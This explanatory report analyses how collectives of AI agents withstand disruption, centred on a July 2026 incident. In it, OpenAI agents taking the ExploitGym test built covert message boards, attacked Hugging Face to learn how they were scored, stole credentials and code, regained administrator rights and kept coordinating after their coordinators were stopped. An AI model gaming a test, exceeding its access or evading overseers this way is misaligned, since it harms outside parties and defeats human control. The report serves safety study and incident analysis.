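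The difference probably comes largely from the kind of fault. A supervisor who receives two versions of a piece of work can spot the bad one, so a hierarchy is a good defence against a careless or dishonest subordinate. If the message to the supervisor is lost, the supervisor has nothing to compare, and one failed link holds up the whole team. The papers may also use "hierarchy" for different arrangements. Since 2024 researchers have added missing agents, lost messages and short radio range to the faults they test, and have increased team sizes from a handful of agents to as many as 50. An attack on a hierarchy of agents is likely to do more damage by cutting its links than by corrupting one of its junior members.

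### How an attacker would differ from a fault

Most of these faults occurred at random or at preset points, whereas a real attacker would choose when to strike. In the study of lost messages, outcomes depended heavily on which handoff failed, so an attacker who knew which message carried the only copy of the evidence could do more harm than the average figures imply.

The teams also had fewer ways to recover than a real collective might. They generally could not open a new channel, recruit more agents or choose another leader, whereas the simulated cannabis networks recovered by finding replacements. With more freedom, the same models might have recovered from some of the disruptions that made them fail here.

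The experiments were small and short, so they could overstate or understate the effects of disruption. No experiment used more than 50 agents, and those with liars used between four and nine. A single liar is one-seventh of a team of seven, but in a team of a thousand its influence would be negligible unless its message reached everyone. Most of the tasks were single questions or short games, so the agents had little time to build up the notes and shared habits that a longer-lived collective would depend on. Stopping an agent 40 seconds into a game destroys far less than stopping one that has been coordinating others for days, and the agent stopped early is much easier to replace.

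## How OpenAI's agents coped with losing their message board and coordinators in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI accidentally created a much larger collective than any in the laboratory studies. About 1,200 of its agents, which it had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. In one week agents lost a message board, many of their coordinators and, for a time, any way to tell who had written a message, though nobody was testing how they cope with disruption.

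The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent has to break into a program through a particular flaw. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw offers no way in. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, noticed traces of one another in an internal service that supplied them all with software, and began leaving messages there. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

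About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. All of them ran on OpenAI's own computers, so the company could have stopped them at any time if it had understood what they were doing.

### Where the evidence comes from

Two researchers from METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), relied on the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of what agents did and thought. It came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

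The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them. Some of the attacking agents ran on the same model. The investigators caught it making mistakes and adopting the agents' point of view, and they warn that it may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were. They also could not rule out that it misled them on purpose.

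The collection of transcripts is nearly complete. When the investigators picked 100 messages at random, they found the exact action that posted 93 of them. But most transcripts lack a small part of the agent's activity, and the times of individual actions are estimates. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say nothing it removed mattered to their conclusions, except where they note it. Several of the episodes below involve only a handful of agents, so they show what copies can do but not how often they do it.

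### A new board within a day

Agents had been leaving one another messages in the software service since May. On 4 July their traffic brought the service down, and the next day OpenAI took it offline. OpenAI brought a rebuilt version online with tighter restrictions early on 6 July. It told the investigators that the rebuild had erased every message on the old board.

Testing resumed on 7 July, and the earliest agents in the investigators' collection started at about 21:00 UTC. By 17:00 the next day, some agents were exchanging messages again. At 23:00, an agent that did not know about this channel posted a request for help elsewhere in the same service, and that location became the main board. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there.

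OpenAI puts the first message on the new board at 16:01, seven hours earlier than the investigators do. Both times may refer to the same agent, because the founder of the main board made test entries for about seven hours before it wrote anything for others to read.

The old messages did not carry over, but the agents may have kept a habit of improvising ways to reach one another. OpenAI says that the agents that found the new way to pass messages ran on a model it had trained while the earlier board existed. Its review of that training found that agents had, in rare cases, improvised channels to reach one another, and that training had reinforced this. OpenAI thinks this probably made the idea more obvious to the agents in July. If so, the rebuild erased the collective's shared memory but not the part of its ability to coordinate that was stored in the model's weights.

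The founder could also have had the idea without any such training, since it could see signs that other agents were using the same service. With so many agents, even a rare idea is likely to occur to one of them. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands. Suppose there were 20,000 and each had a 1 in 5,000 chance of starting a board on the first day. The chance that none of them would do so is

(1 − 1/5,000)^20,000 ≈ 0.02

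and one board is enough, because others can find it and join. An attacker who wipes such a channel but leaves the agents running, with some service they all share, should expect them to open another.

The agents still lost their administrator rights over the service in the rebuild. They had held these rights since 26 June and did not regain them until 13 July, partly because OpenAI had closed the flaw they had used. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that the earlier agents had left in the service and used it to become administrators again the same day. Nobody had cleared this material, which a wipe would have removed.

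### A founder passes on its work

On the morning of 9 July, about ten hours after the main board opened, another agent with the same task as the board's founder introduced itself. It had far more left than the founder of its budget, the amount of computing OpenAI allowed an agent before its run ended. The founder decided that the newcomer could take over its research and sent it a file of notes, split across several messages. The successor learned from the notes that the founder had already examined one part of the system, so it did not need to repeat that work.

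Agents often wrote the time in their messages. Judging by these times, the successor was assigning work to other agents a little over 70 minutes after it introduced itself, and it had made 31 assignments by about 13:00. This fits the prediction that a collective of copies loses little time when a coordinator's notes survive.

However, the founder was not cut off in the middle of its work. It chose what to pass on, could answer questions, and was still running later that day. The collective was also lucky that an agent with the same task and a large budget turned up. If the founder had stopped suddenly at 08:00, other agents would have had its messages on the board but not its notes.

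The successor became the board's leading coordinator. It told hundreds of agents what to work on, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active. Its share was closer to 20 per cent on 9 July and about 5 per cent by 11 July, when other coordinators had become busier. Agents also passed on parts of their assignments, so its influence extended beyond the agents it instructed directly. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that could be traced back to it. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 50 per cent.

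An attacker who stopped this coordinator on 9 July would have removed the source of about a fifth of new assignments. Agents already at work would have kept their tasks and could still have reached one another, because their messages went through the board. The collective had several centres of authority, but it relied mainly on the board for communication. Agents had other channels, including other parts of the same service and outside websites, but the investigators think these carried only a small minority of the important messages.

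### An owner who did not answer

Agents on the board developed rules for managing shared files. One agent would own a file, and only the owner was supposed to change it. An agent could post "HOLD" to ask others to wait or "VETO" to object to a plan. The software did not enforce these customs.

In one case a file that a team needed disappeared from shared storage, and its owner did not respond. A teammate had a copy and tested it, but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write the file. It recalled that another agent with the same problem had waited and then restored an approved copy. Following that example, it announced a countdown on the board and, when nobody objected, put its copy in place. The owner later returned, thanked the teammate and agreed not to write to the file.

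When a leader disappears, identical copies of an agent may all wait or all take over. A public countdown can prevent this, because the first agent to announce one claims the job and the others can see the claim. The agents here had no prearranged list of deputies and took their procedure from an earlier case.

The procedure treats silence as consent, so it depends on the other agents having the time and the means to object. Another agent announced a riskier plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Nobody answered, and the agent went ahead. If an attacker blocked the board for the length of a countdown, every plan announced just before the block would seem to have the group's approval.

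Objections did work when somebody had time to make them. One agent found that it could send email from a computer the agents had broken into, and it asked on the message board whether it should email a researcher to request access to a data set. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (deceiving a person to get access), and the first dropped the idea. Any agent could therefore stop a particular action if the others were willing to listen, but the investigators describe nobody who could have stopped the whole collective.

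### Agents that lost their memory

The agents' virtual computers sometimes reset without warning, returning an agent to an earlier state. A wave of resets came on 9 July, and two larger ones followed around midnight on 10–11 July. After a reset, an agent forgot what it had recently done, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent found messages that it had evidently written but did not remember sending.

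After the early resets, some agents started saving copies of their notes on the board, where the loss of one computer could not destroy them. Others set up automatic reports that a computer was still running, so that everyone would know when one had stopped. Agents lost an estimated 3 to 4 per cent of their activity to resets after they had found the board. That loss is too small to show how the collective would have managed if resets had been constant.

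The board also helped agents learn from losses they had caused themselves. On 9 July, after others urged it to try a risky experiment, one agent volunteered and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, others were warning everyone not to repeat the experiment. That evening, several agents trying another risky technique fell silent, and another agent told everybody to stop. Seven agents had stopped running within five minutes, and no other five-minute interval in the surrounding 16 hours had more than four. The investigators did not confirm that the technique was the cause.

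Agents took such risks knowingly. Coordinators appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to try experiments that would probably end their runs or ruin their scores. Many agreed because the results would help the others. An opponent could therefore have done little to deter the collective by threatening individual agents.

### An accidental impostor

For more than four days, anyone who could post to the board could do so under any name. At about 07:00 on 13 July, an agent admitted that it had confused two names, posted as another agent and set off an unwanted action. Another agent reasoned that a message could just as well come from a malicious impostor.

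An agent called CDA23, one of the most important coordinators that day, responded by publishing a cryptographic key and signing its messages. By about 08:00 a second agent had checked a signature and said so on the board. At least 19 agents published keys by the end of the day, and they sent 429 signed messages. Some signed only important messages, such as permission to go ahead with a plan.

The agents responded impressively fast, taking about an hour to agree on a remedy and start using it. However, they had no outside authority to confirm their identities, so the first agent to claim a name and publish a key for it would own that name, even if another agent had used it before. At least one agent also appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

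The episode was an accident, so it is weak evidence of how the agents would have resisted deliberate deception. It does suggest that false orders would have been a promising attack before 13 July and harder to carry out afterwards. Agents that found the board after that date adopted the signing method, so the defence outlasted many of the agents that had built it.

### Duplicated work and shared mistakes

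The leading coordinator complained in its reasoning of "too many duplicate efforts". One agent asked the others to hold off, found that somebody had changed its files anyway, and rushed to change them back before a program ran with the wrong contents. Others set off false alarms while testing automatic messages and had to apologize. The top level of the board grew so crowded that listing it produced 14 megabytes of text, so agents created separate mailboxes. Two agents apparently invented mailboxes independently, about five hours apart. Nobody used the first one, but other agents adopted the second. This suggests that similar agents facing the same problem can reach the same solution without copying it, which would help a collective rebuild lost procedures.

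The agents' most wasteful mistake was one they made together. Within hours of the board opening, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. But after reading a paper about ExploitGym, they concluded that OpenAI would also check their transcripts to see whether they had found the answer in the intended way. OpenAI made no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the answer. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool the check they expected.

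This looks like the common-mode failure one would expect of copies, but the agents had also read the same paper and the same board, so people in their position might have reached the same wrong conclusion. The mistake was hard to correct because submitting an answer ended an agent's run, so it could not tell the others how it had done.

False claims that the agents could check did not last as long. When one agent announced that the next wave of resets would come at a certain time, others soon pointed out that it had not. Another wrong forecast did persuade some agents to hurry their plans. The copies did not all believe or all reject these claims, which contradicts a strict version of the third prediction. Their different information and tasks seem to have protected them somewhat.

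The collective never found a general way to cheat the test in the period studied. It did reach milestones that the investigators thought a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, but they could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

### The sudden stop on 12 July

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment. Nobody has established why. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents killed them, because the agents had not been discussing a shared deadline and came from two batches with different starting times. The researchers did not check how the transcripts ended.

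The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol identify the 11 most important coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face, and all 11 had stopped by early that morning. Activity on the board, which had peaked on 11 July, fell sharply. The fall alone does not show that decapitation worked, because many ordinary agents stopped too. Suppose that 600 agents each send ten messages an hour and 400 of them stop, including all the coordinators. The board then carries 2,000 messages an hour instead of 6,000, even if losing the coordinators has no effect on the remaining agents. Measuring that effect would require knowing whether each remaining agent did less or duplicated more of the others' work, which the investigators do not report.

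The work had also stopped producing useful results. The agents were trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test, and had found little about this in Hugging Face's systems. The leading coordinator from 9 July had sent agents to look for a link between those systems and the test, and it seems to have lost interest when they found none. Activity might therefore have fallen somewhat even without a sudden stop.

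The attack continued. According to OpenAI, agents collected more passwords and keys from Hugging Face's systems in the afternoon of 12 July, and copied private source code shortly before 01:00 on 13 July, more than 23 hours after the coordinators had disappeared. New leaders emerged, or existing ones became more prominent. CDA23 was directing agents on 13 July, when they regained administrator rights over OpenAI's software service. The survivors still had the board, with the tools and stolen credentials that others had posted there, so they did not have to start again.

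The episode shows that a collective which suddenly loses many members, including its most important coordinators, can keep pursuing a complicated task for about a day using what they left behind. It is weaker evidence that copies can carry on without their leaders, because the stop removed other agents along with the 11 coordinators. There is also no comparison case in which a stop removed the same number of ordinary agents but spared the coordinators. Nor does the episode show how much faster the work would have gone if the lost agents had survived.

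Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Some did not recognize this as a countermeasure. One got an error message, guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. Another tested a stolen credential, found that it no longer worked and posted on the message board that this approach had failed, which saved others from trying it.

### How OpenAI ended it

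On 27 June, before the attack, OpenAI staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the software service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not grasp the significance of the messages at the time.

On 19 July a security alert flagged unusual activity in the service. OpenAI's responders began shutting down the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later, and the next day they disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for the board. They stopped the agents and closed the channel at almost the same time, whereas on 6 July they had wiped the channel and then started new agents that could build another. By 23 July they believed they had shut down every agent running on that family of internal models and locked away the weights. Six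 days later they found one more version still running and shut it down.
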